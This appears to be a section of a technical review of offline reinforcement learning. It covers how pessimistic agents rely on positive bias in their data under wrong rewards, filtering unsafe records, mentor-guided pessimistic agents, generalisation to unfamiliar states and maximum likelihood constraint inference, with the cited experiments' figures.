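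Length bias accounts for much of the pattern across the robots. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so the long recordings are those where it stayed up, and in the medium Hopper data the score is almost proportional to the length. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so staying inside those data does not favor running fast. Agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better there than cloning.

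On the medium-expert HalfCheetah data, they did much worse. The data's average score, 64.4, is halfway between the averages of the medium data (40.7) and the expert data (88.1). With the negated reward, ATAC scored 41.0, almost exactly the medium level. The data include both slow and fast running, and the negated reward favoured slow running.

### Results for the other algorithms

PSPI behaved much like ATAC. The decision transformer's scores barely changed with the reward, presumably because it doesn't explicitly maximise return. On the medium Hopper data, it scored 62.4 with the true reward and between 62.6 and 63.5 with the wrong ones. IQL scored 57.4 with the true reward, 53.1 with zero rewards, 59.0 with random rewards and 63.0 with negated rewards.

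CQL's low scores on Walker2d are weak evidence about wrong rewards. On the medium data, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. But before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also changed the Hopper and Walker2d data by deleting the transitions in which the robot falls. Without this step, falling would count as a recorded way to end, and an agent could stay inside the data by falling over. When they deleted the falls but kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1, so the deletion is enough to explain the collapse. ATAC scored 86.4 with the same deletion and the true reward, almost the same as without the deletion.

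The second group of tests used 15 tasks from Meta-World, a simulation in which a robot arm manipulates objects. Each dataset held 10 recordings from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with heavy noise. The tests then ran the learned policies on 50 goals that weren't in the data. ATAC's success rates on five of the tasks, in per cent, show the range of results.

| Task | Cloned | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
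|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 58 | 82 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| Reach a point | 59 | 86 | 81 | 83 | 81 |
| Push an object | 19 | 48 | 48 | 34 | 27 |
| Pick and place | 15 | 38 | 35 | 35 | 24 |
| Open a drawer | 88 | 72 | 35 | 41 | 69 |

With the random and negated rewards, no step lowers the total, so the longest recordings, which are the failures, have the highest recorded totals. ATAC succeeded anyway because failed recordings are cut off at 500 steps, with no information about what follows, while successful ones carry a flag that marks the goal as a final state. Li and colleagues added that flag. In the original Meta-World, successes and failures all last 500 steps, and the data generally have no positive bias. A small choice about how to record success can therefore decide whether an agent learns the task without a meaningful reward.

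### When broader data hurt

Researchers usually advise collecting data that are as varied as possible, since varied data are more likely to cover a good policy. But in the constrained problem, every addition to the support also permits more policies, and the agent uses the reward to choose among them. The Hopper scores show both effects. With the true reward, ATAC scored 84.8 on the medium data and 101.5 on the more varied medium-replay data, and PSPI scored 94.5 and 101.4. With the negated reward, ATAC scored 91.5 on medium and 48.1 on medium-replay, and PSPI scored 89.4 and 31.0. If the reward is unreliable, narrow data from a competent source may be the better choice.

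Li and colleagues describe offline learning as "doubly robust", because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. But the data matter more, because pessimism limits which actions the agent will take, whatever the reward. Suppose a hospital's records show that its doctors hardly ever gave an effective treatment to women. A pessimistic agent with a perfectly correct reward, such as patient survival, will still tend to withhold the treatment from women, since giving it lies outside the data. Changing that result would require different data. Li and colleagues warn that when data are biased against the user's intentions, even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour, and that relabelling the data with a new reward can't easily correct gender or racial bias.

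### Deleting the unsafe records

If an agent stays inside its data, one way to make it safe is to remove the unsafe data. Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data's support, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will visit only safe states with high probability, whatever the rewards are. Developers who use this method need to know which records are unsafe, but they don't have to show the agent examples of harm, which they may have no ethical way to collect.

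Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulations where a simple robot or a car earns rewards while trying to avoid costs such as hitting hazards. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, using the true rewards. They compared these agents with the best specialised safe-learning algorithm on each dataset, which had learned from the full data, including costs. An agent passes if its total cost stays under about 34.

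ATAC passed on 9 of the 16 datasets, PSPI on 6 and the specialised algorithms on 7. That is a good result for such a crude method, but it falls short of the theorem's guarantee. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit, compared with 0.7 to 2.5 times for the specialised algorithms. Even the lowest cost of any filtered agent was 17 units, about half the limit, although its training data contained no cost. ATAC also earned less reward than the specialised algorithm on 11 of the 16 datasets.

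Deleting records satisfies only the theorem's first condition. The remaining records may not contain enough to get through an episode safely, and a neural network that takes continuous positions as input can only approximate where the support ends. Li and colleagues also chose the settings by running the agents and measuring their costs. They call the results preliminary and suggest that more careful filtering might do better.

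### How later work has used the finding

Researchers who learn rewards from human judgements had already encountered the problem. In preference-based learning, people compare pairs of short recordings, a model infers a reward from their choices, and an offline algorithm trains on that reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that on many offline benchmarks, replacing all rewards with zeros or a constant gave results similar to or better than the true rewards. The exceptions included highly varied data and data from several tasks at once. Researchers can't use a benchmark to test whether a learned reward is good if zeros work as well as the true rewards on it.

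Later researchers have largely accepted the finding and changed their tests. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets on which an agent can't easily do well just by staying inside the data. On the box-closing data, IQL succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the true reward and 10 per cent with a reward that a standard method had learned from 500 comparisons. On the drawer-opening data, the rates were 100 and 98 per cent, so reward quality still matters little on some tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mostly avoids D4RL for the same reason and uses exploratory data from another simulator.

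Li and colleagues recommended also training every algorithm on wrong rewards, to separate what it learns from the reward from what it gets from the data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) follows this advice in part by reporting IQL's score on each task with the true reward and with all rewards set to zero. On most tasks, the scores from learned rewards fall between these two. The paper also notes that when the data comes only from experts, the reward has little effect on offline algorithms, which behave like behavior cloning.

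### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the agent stays inside the data as a side effect of pessimism about value. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid the unfamiliar on purpose, in settings so complicated that states hardly ever recur and the idea of support doesn't work. They add that if the world changes, an action that was safe yesterday may not be safe today. Their agent therefore reasons about world-models, which are complete hypotheses of how the world works, instead of counting state-action pairs.

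The agent starts with a large set of world-models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities after every observation. To choose actions, it collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy whose worst expected return across those models is highest. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A bold policy returns 0.8, 0.7 and 0 in them, and a cautious policy returns 0.5 in all three. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the bold policy, whose worst case is 0.7. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third model, where the bold policy returns 0, so it chooses the cautious policy.

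An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

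Cohen and Hutter prove two main results about this agent. First, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. Second, take any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster, and that a program of suitable complexity could recognise. The probability that the agent itself never causes this event for the first time is at least

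1 − (1 − β)/(k × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and k is a constant that depends on the event. If w = 0.01 and k = 0.1, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999. If the mentor first acts for long enough to raise the probability of the true model to 0.5, β = 0.9995 is enough.

The proof uses an alternative world-model that matches the true one until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. As long as the event has never happened, all observations fit both models equally well, so the alternative's probability stays at a fixed fraction k of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the alternative into account and so assigns causing the event a worst-case value of zero. It therefore does something else or asks the mentor. This works even if nobody has described the event in advance or knows that it is bad.

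By the same argument, the agent would avoid good unprecedented events unless the mentor causes them first. The guarantee depends on the mentor's behavior. It no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it, even by mistake, just as a single bad action in a dataset brings that action inside the support.

The agent can still improve on its mentor by favouring the better of the actions the mentor takes, much as an offline algorithm picks out the better recorded actions. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to outperform humans at many real tasks, because people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent certain, but their argument for this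 is informal.

The agent's limitations are mainly practical. Running it with a realistic set of world-models would take an infeasible amount of computation. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that such bounds are impossible in general environments, where one wrong step can be irreversible. The theory also assumes that the set of world-models includes the true one, and that a trustworthy mentor is available whenever the agent asks. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset has no mentor to ask, so it must either act on what it has learned or stop.

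*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) extends this work to the common method of penalising a policy for differing from an imitator of trusted behaviour. The usual penalty, KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely an action is, so always taking an action to which the imitator gives one chance in a million adds only about 14 units to the penalty. A careful Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about the trusted person, seldom rules anything out completely, and a reward-seeking policy can exploit those small probabilities. The paper proposes a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I might never do", which it implements with a pessimistic imitator whose probabilities for all actions can add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks for help instead of acting.

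## States outside the data: the rotational reacher and attempts to return to familiar ground

Penalties on unsupported actions work by comparing the actions available in a state. In a state that the data never contain, every action is unsupported, so the penalties don't help the agent choose. Pessimistic value iteration, for example, subtracts the same penalty from every action's estimated value there, which leaves their order unchanged. CQL's penalty doesn't apply there, because it is averaged only over recorded states. The agent's choice then depends on how its network extends the values it learned from recorded states to new ones.

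An agent can end up in a state outside the data when something knocks it off a recorded path, as when a walking robot trips. It can also start in one, as when a robot trained in one building has to work in another. The long-run pessimism in the wrong-reward experiments makes an agent avoid steps that lead outside the data, but it helps little once the agent is already there.

### New levels of familiar games

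In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) measured how well offline methods cope with new starting points. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels, so a new level has the same rules but a different layout. For each game, the offline methods learned from a million transitions that an expert agent, trained online, had collected on 200 levels. The methods then played levels they had never seen.

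Cloning scored higher than BCQ, CQL and IQL on the new levels of 12 of the 16 games. It also did so on the same 12 games when half the data came from an agent that scored half as well as the expert. The table gives average scores on five games with expert data, first on the training levels and then on new ones.

| Game | Cloning | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.4 → 7.9 | 8.3 → 1.5 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
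| Climber | 8.3 → 4.9 | 2.2 → 0.9 | 1.9 → 1.0 | 5.2 → 2.3 |
| Maze | 9.0 → 4.5 | 7.8 → 2.5 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 7.5 → 2.7 |
| BossFight | 7.2 → 5.9 | 7.4 → 6.5 | 8.6 → 8.1 | 8.5 → 7.6 |
| StarPilot | 20.9 → 17.7 | 25.9 → 22.2 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 |

These scores reflect both failure to learn the training levels and failure to transfer to new ones. On Miner, CQL lost about two thirds of its score on new levels and cloning lost about a third, so CQL transferred worse. On Climber, BCQ and CQL did badly even on the training levels, so they failed to learn the game from 200 levels at once. With the mixed data, the average drop from training levels to new ones was similar for all methods, which suggests that much of the problem is in learning rather than transfer.

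When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested the offline methods on a single level with mixed data, the methods matched or beat cloning on most games, as earlier studies would predict. They did worse than cloning when there were many levels. Cloning also did better in a simulated online shop, where the agent must find and buy the product that a written instruction describes. After training on human demonstrations, it had a higher average score than BCQ and CQL on new instructions.

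Every method did better with more varied data. Spreading a fixed total of one million transitions over more levels (up to 100,000) raised scores on new levels a lot and hardly changed scores on the training levels. Taking ten times as many transitions from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. An agent that will meet new situations therefore benefits much more from data on many different situations than from more data on the same ones, although broad data also allow more bad behaviour if the reward is wrong.

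Two papers from 2025 treat the problem as unsolved. *Imagined Autocurricula* uses Procgen games chosen partly because offline methods had done poorly on them. In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues start from the same failure and propose methods that are still pessimistic but are designed for unseen environments.

### The case for milder pessimism

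A common explanation for poor generalisation is that the methods are too pessimistic, but the D4RL evidence for this doesn't settle what happens in states the agent doesn't know. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that methods that never evaluate an unrecorded action seem too conservative, particularly when the data lack the best actions and there are very many to choose from. The paper behind MCQ, one of the looser relatives of CQL, claimed that pessimism should be as mild as possible. The D4RL scores of these looser methods support the claim, but D4RL trains and tests a robot in the same environment, so the scores show that an agent can gain by trying actions slightly outside the data in states it knows.

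Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) reached a different answer to that second question in *Generalization in offline RL*. They argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount.

### Four positions of a robot arm

The test problem, the rotational reacher, is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. In each episode, the shoulder is fixed at one point on a circle, and the hand must reach the circle's centre. The agent trains on four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested on 100 others drawn at random from around the circle.

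Rotating the whole scene changes the coordinates that the agent receives but not the task. The same shoulder and elbow movements bring the hand to the centre from 0 degrees and from 37 degrees, so the true value of each action does not depend on the angle. An agent that learned this symmetry from the four training positions would do equally well at every angle.

Weltevrede and colleagues measure pessimism as the largest gap between a true value and its estimate. To isolate its effect, they analyse a network trained on pessimistic values fixed in advance, rather than running an offline algorithm. Their first theorem assumes that the values are the same at all four positions and that the best action still ranks first by a large enough margin. A very wide network trained on these values will, with high probability, also choose the best action at every other angle, however large the pessimism.

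The proof compares the network's output at a new angle with its output at the nearest training position. The average output of such networks over infinitely many random starting weights is the same at all four positions, and between them it can change only by an amount that depends on the distance. A single network's output also differs from that average by a limited amount. If the change is at most 0.06 and the difference at most 0.04, any estimate is off by at most 0.1, so the best action still has the highest estimate when its margin is above 0.2.

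By the second theorem, mild pessimism can do worse than extreme pessimism if it breaks the symmetry. In the counter-example, an agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other two do nothing. With γ = 0.9, the true values of the three actions are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every position. Suppose pessimism of size 1 lowers some of these values as follows.

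| Position | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

No value in the table is above the truth, and action 1 ranks first in every row, so the agent behaves perfectly at all four positions. But if the values of actions 2 and 3 are plotted as a pair for each position, the four points move around a circle as the angle changes. A network that follows this circle will give action 2 a value of 0.4 and action 3 a value of 1.11 at 45 degrees. The agent then keeps picking action 3 without moving and earns nothing. Underestimates at the recorded positions have produced an overestimate between them. This depends on the network following the curve, since a straight line between 0 and 90 degrees would leave action 3 at a harmless 0.9.

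The drift grows with the absolute size of the values that the network learns, and both proofs assume that pessimistic values are no larger in absolute size than the true ones. Pessimism doesn't guarantee this, because lowering a value of 1 by 10 gives −9, so both proofs seem to need it as an extra condition. The evidence for extreme pessimism therefore comes more from the experiment than from the theorems.

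Weltevrede and colleagues took approximately correct values from an agent trained online at one position and copied them to the other three. For the symmetric version, they subtracted the same amount from the value of every action except the best. For the asymmetric version, they subtracted 0.01 from the value of every action except the best, then lowered the values of two of the poor actions in a cycle like the one above. The highest possible return is about 1, and the figures are averages over 50 runs.

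| Amount of pessimism | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism did no harm even when it was ten times larger than any possible return, while asymmetric pessimism a hundred times milder did clearly worse. But the symmetric version also lowered the value of every action except the best one, which widened the best action's lead and made the right choice easier. This advantage has nothing to do with symmetry, and it probably explains why scores on new positions rose with pessimism. In the asymmetric version, the best action's lead over most actions stayed at about 0.01. The harm from breaking the symmetry is therefore closer to the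 fall from 0.76 to 0.68 than to the gap between 0.68 and 0.99. At the highest level, the asymmetric agent failed even at the training positions, so that column is weak evidence about transfer.

The experiment also required knowing which action was best. A real offline algorithm lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data, and the best action may be one of them.

### Data from a single position

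In offline learning, where a method is pessimistic depends on what the data covers, and that coverage is seldom symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained CQL and IQL on ten episodes from a single shoulder position. The expert data came from a good policy, the suboptimal data from the same policy with 60 per cent random actions, and the mixed data contained five episodes of each.

They then tried to supply the missing symmetry through data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the data. The usual way is to rotate each recorded state by a multiple of 90 degrees and train on the copies as if they were real. An alternative is to train on the original data and add a consistency term, which penalises the network for giving different outputs for a state and its rotated copy. This term only trains the network to do the same thing everywhere, whereas training on the copies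 teaches it what to do at the other positions. The table shows average returns at new positions over 20 runs.

| Algorithm and data | No augmentation | Rotated copies | Consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

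Without augmentation, CQL scored perfectly at the position it trained on and between 0.30 and 0.54 elsewhere. Augmenting with either rotated copies or a consistency term made a large difference. The consistency term was much better than rotated copies for IQL on the two weaker datasets, but for CQL it was clearly better only on expert data.

IQL trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. Augmenting only the value network's training data left IQL's scores almost unchanged, because the action network, which acts at test time, had still learned only from the original states. An agent can have accurate values and still act badly in a new state. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) similarly separates learning the values, turning them into a policy, and getting that policy to generalise.

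These runs vary the augmentation and not the pessimism, so they don't test the theorems directly. Before adding any augmentation, though, Weltevrede and colleagues tried CQL penalty strengths of 0.5, 5 and 10 and judged them partly on new positions. They chose 5 for the expert and suboptimal data and 10 for the mixed data. This is evidence against the view that the mildest pessimism transfers best, but it is weak, because each setting had five runs and other settings changed at the same time.

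The study covers one simulated task and two algorithms, and its theorems concern infinitely wide networks. Weltevrede and colleagues add that the approach may be practical only when someone knows the symmetry in advance. The symmetry of a rotating arm is easy to know, but nobody can write down the transformation that turns one Procgen level into another, so the results don't show how to fix the failures that Mediratta and colleagues found.

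### Lower values for unfamiliar states

Another approach is to send the agent back to states it knows. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, did this by extending CQL's penalty from actions to states. Their method, PessORL, adds one term to CQL's training goal:

ε × [average value of unfamiliar states − average value of recorded states]

Minimising this term pushes the first average down and the second up, so the agent should favour familiar states more. The number ε sets the strength of this effect.

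PessORL first detects unfamiliar states by training several models to predict the next state from the current state and action. It treats disagreement among the models as a sign of unfamiliarity. If three models predict positions of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance is about 0.007. If they predict 0, 2 and 4, it is about 2.7, so the second state counts 400 times as much in the penalty. The penalty also gives extra weight to states with high estimated values, since the agent might otherwise leave familiar states to reach them.

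Li, Tang and colleagues prove that, ignoring sampling error, the learned values stay below the true ones if ε is small enough relative to the strength of CQL's action penalty. They also prove that unfamiliar states get lower values on average if ε is large enough. Getting both guarantees may therefore require a strong action penalty, which makes the method more cautious overall.

The most direct test used two simulated mazes. The training data held about 1,000 expert runs, all from the same start to the same goal, but the test runs began at random points. PessORL had higher returns than CQL, BEAR and behavior cloning in both mazes. It also scored higher than CQL on 22 of 24 D4RL tasks, including 76 to 63 on Hopper data from a half-trained policy, though the difference was often smaller than the variation between runs.

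On expert data for HalfCheetah, cloning scored 94, CQL 80 and PessORL 71. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute such results to overly low value estimates, and say their measure of unfamiliarity may be inaccurate in high-dimensional problems. PessORL's mechanism is also rather indirect, because its updates use only recorded transitions and it trains its policy only in recorded states. The low values it gives other states can influence behaviour only through network weights shared between states, and nothing teaches the agent which action leads back to familiar states.

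### Practising the way back

Later methods train the policy to recover from unfamiliar states. They add random noise to a recorded state to produce a slightly unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" (OOD), state, and teach the policy what to do there. An early method, SDC, required the policy's next states to match those that the recorded behaviour would have produced. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is too strict, because an agent that has strayed only needs to return to somewhere the data cover well, not to one particular state.

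Density-aware safety perception (DASP) first trains a single model to predict an action's outcome and estimate how common that outcome is in the data. It then trains the policy in four steps.

1. The algorithm adds noise to a recorded state.
2. The policy chooses an action in the noisy state.
3. The model predicts the next state and scores how common it is. The score stops counting beyond a threshold, so the agent has no reason to seek out the very commonest states.
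4. The policy changes so as to raise this score in noisy states, multiplied by a weight α, along with the estimated value of its actions in recorded states.

DASP averaged 89.0 on the 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 86.2 for OSR, an earlier recovery method, and 67.4 for CQL. On the AntMaze tasks it tied with another recovery method, SCAS, at about 68.5.

A more relevant test pushed the robots into states outside the data with simulated forces. The next table compares scores without pushes and with the largest pushes for agents trained on data from a half-trained policy. RORL is a conservative method that smooths its estimates around recorded states.

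| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66.8 → 35.4 | 47.1 → 34.0 | 67.1 → 50.8 | 70.4 → 54.6 |
| Hopper | 104.8 → 82.1 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 105.5 → 94.7 | 108.6 → 89.5 |
| Walker2d | 102.4 → 71.8 | 81.1 → 65.3 | 102.0 → 88.6 | 108.6 → 89.1 |

The pushes hurt OSR and DASP much less than RORL, which lost almost half its score on HalfCheetah. DASP's advantage over OSR comes mostly from its higher score without pushes, since OSR lost a smaller share of its score on Hopper and Walker2d. The test didn't include CQL, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary action penalty would have worked under the pushes.

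Pulling the agent too strongly towards familiar states lowers performance. On HalfCheetah, DASP scored 70.4 with α = 0.1 and 51.6 with α = 100. Jiang and colleagues also treat common states as safe, which is right only if the people or programs that produced the data usually avoided bad situations. For example, traffic jams would be some of the most common states in a log of commuter driving.

Recovery also requires that some action lead back to a familiar state. A robot that has been pushed can regain its balance, but the reacher's shoulder can't move, so at 45 degrees no action leads to a recorded state. Similarly, no action turns a new Procgen level into an old one. In both cases the agent has to rely on whatever its network generalizes from the data.

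## Maximum likelihood constraint inference: when everything undemonstrated counts as forbidden

Offline methods avoid an untried action because its value is unknown, whereas constraint inference may classify the action as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to infer this from probabilities. They also pointed out that, unless restricted, the method always forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do.

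### The prohibition that best explains a detour

The learner starts with a known reward, demonstrated trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and a model of the environment that leaves out the constraints the learner has to infer. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. The learner tries to infer both limits from the driving, so a "constraint" can be a rule or a physical limit. It can apply to a state, an action, or a feature (a property that several states or actions share).

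The method assumes that the demonstrators are good at earning reward but not perfect. The probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all possible trajectories. The number β says how careful the demonstrators are. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best trajectory. It is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

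A set of prohibitions, C, removes every trajectory that breaks it. The other trajectories keep their weights, so the sum falls from Z to a smaller number, Z(C). If no demonstration breaks C, the probability of seeing N independent demonstrations is

(the product of their weights) / Z(C)^N

and if any demonstration breaks C, it is zero. The product is the same for every C, so the likeliest C is the one with the smallest Z(C) that no demonstration breaks. To make Z(C) small, the learner has to remove the trajectories that had the most probability to begin with. It therefore forbids whatever the demonstrators would probably have done but never did.

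### Why forbidding more always fits better

Every trajectory adds a positive amount to Z, even a very unlikely one, so removing any undemonstrated trajectory raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is always highest when it forbids every pair that the demonstrations don't contain.

Scobee and Sastry suggest three ways to keep the learner from forbidding everything undemonstrated. It could choose from a short list of plausible constraints, penalize larger constraint sets, or build the set from minimal constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature, and stop early. They use the third, because the number of possible combinations of constraints grows exponentially. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses a size penalty in a neural-network version of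 the method.

The algorithm adds one prohibition at a time.

1. For each candidate, it computes the share of trajectories that would break the prohibition at least once, given the prohibitions already in place.
2. It discards any candidate that a demonstration breaks and picks the one with the largest share.
3. It measures how much the new prohibition would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model. This is a measure of how badly the model predicts the demonstrated frequencies, and it is zero when they match.
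4. If the reduction is larger than a threshold, it keeps the prohibition and starts again. Otherwise it stops.

Picking prohibitions one at a time can miss the best combination, but the loss is limited. After i rounds, the chosen set removes at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i prohibitions would remove. This bound is 75 per cent for two prohibitions and stays above 63 per cent for any number.

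### Three routes

Suppose three routes of lengths 3, 4 and 8 lead to a goal, and the reward is minus the length. All the demonstrators take the route of length 4. The weights are e⁻³ = 0.0498, e⁻⁴ = 0.0183 and e⁻⁸ = 0.0003, so Z is 0.0684. The table shows how the probability of each route and the KL divergence change as the learner adds prohibitions.

| Forbidden | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 8 | KL divergence |
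|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 1.318 |
| The short route | – | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| The short and long routes | – | 1 | – | 0 |

Forbidding the short route raises the probability of the demonstrated route from 0.27 to 0.98. Forbidding the long route as well raises it only to 1. The divergence falls by 1.30 in the first step and by 0.018 in the second, so with a threshold of 0.1 the method keeps the first prohibition and rejects the second.

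If a prohibition removes a share m of the probability, the divergence falls by −ln(1 − m). A threshold of 0.1 therefore keeps a prohibition only if it rules out more than about 9.5 per cent of what the learner expected to see. Without a threshold, the learner would also forbid the long route, although there was little reason to take it.

Scobee and Sastry chose this stopping rule because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrators on the middle route, forbidding the long route makes the data about 76 million times more likely, though it explains each walker's behaviour only slightly better. But under a rule that ignores the number of demonstrations, one person's choice counts as much as a habit shared by thousands. Suppose nothing is forbidden and the learner sees a single walker, who takes the shortest route. The middle route had a probability of 0.27,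 so forbidding it lowers the divergence by 0.31, and the learner wrongly forbids it. With ten independent walkers, the chance that none takes the middle route is about 4 per cent, so the learner would probably learn that it is allowed.

### The gridworld and the 16 volunteers

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent moves from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner and can step diagonally, and the reward is minus the distance travelled. The learner doesn't know which states, actions and features are forbidden. Given 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly identified prohibitions of all three kinds.

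The algorithm also missed some real prohibitions. One was on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway, so the algorithm did not infer a prohibition from its absence in the demonstrations.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, and counted how many of the inferred prohibitions were false. False prohibitions became more common as the threshold fell and less common as demonstrations were added. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely but many of its prohibitions were false, so a good fit to the data is poor evidence that the learner has found the real rules. They chose a threshold of 0.1 because, with enough demonstrations, it gave few false prohibitions and still fitted the data fairly well.

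In the other test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed goal, around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and let the algorithm forbid only squares. They learned the reward from earlier recordings of people walking the same task without the obstacle, rather than just assuming that people take the shortest path.

The algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the room. It didn't mark every square of the obstacle, but the squares it marked made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free squares as forbidden. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, but would probably have marked more free squares as forbidden too.

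### Passed-up reward and mere absence

With no restriction on the possible constraints, maximum likelihood inference forbids every undemonstrated state-action pair. Batch-constrained Q-learning imposes the same rule in small finite problems, and a sufficiently pessimistic offline agent follows it without an explicit constraint. But constraint inference can treat a reward that a competent demonstrator passed up as evidence of a prohibition, whereas an action's absence from an ordinary log doesn't show that it is forbidden.

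Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, give a formula that makes the difference precise. Let p be the probability, before seeing any data, that a certain prohibition exists. Let Φ be the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would break it. After N independent demonstrations that don't break it, Bayes' rule gives

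probability of the prohibition = p / (p + (1 − Φ)^N × (1 − p))

(The printed version has a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule requires a plus.) In the three-route example, Φ is 0.73 for the short route. If the learner starts from p = 0.1, seeing one walker take the middle route raises the probability that the short route is closed to 0.29, and seeing five raises it to 0.99. For the long route, once the short one is closed, Φ is only 0.018. Seeing five walkers raises the probability that the long route is closed from 0.10 to 0.11, and seeing a hundred raises it to 0.41. If Φ is zero, the probability stays at p however many people the learner watches.

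The formula assumes at most one prohibition, and Stocking and colleagues say the calculation soon becomes intractable otherwise. They also warn against comparing forbidden regions of different sizes. A large region covers more of the paths people might have taken, so a ban on it would account for more of their odd behaviour, whether or not it is really off limits. In a simulated pendulum test with 100 regions of equal size, their method usually ranked the one that was actually forbidden among the top five after nine demonstrations.

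Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had earlier inferred constraints from the rewards that demonstrators passed up, without using probabilities. If a demonstrator is optimal, any better path that obeys the known rules must break an unknown one. They tested this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area, where the demonstrators had to find the shortest permitted paths. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden areas. The table shows how many remain.

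| Demonstrations | Using only the visited cells | Also using the passed-up paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

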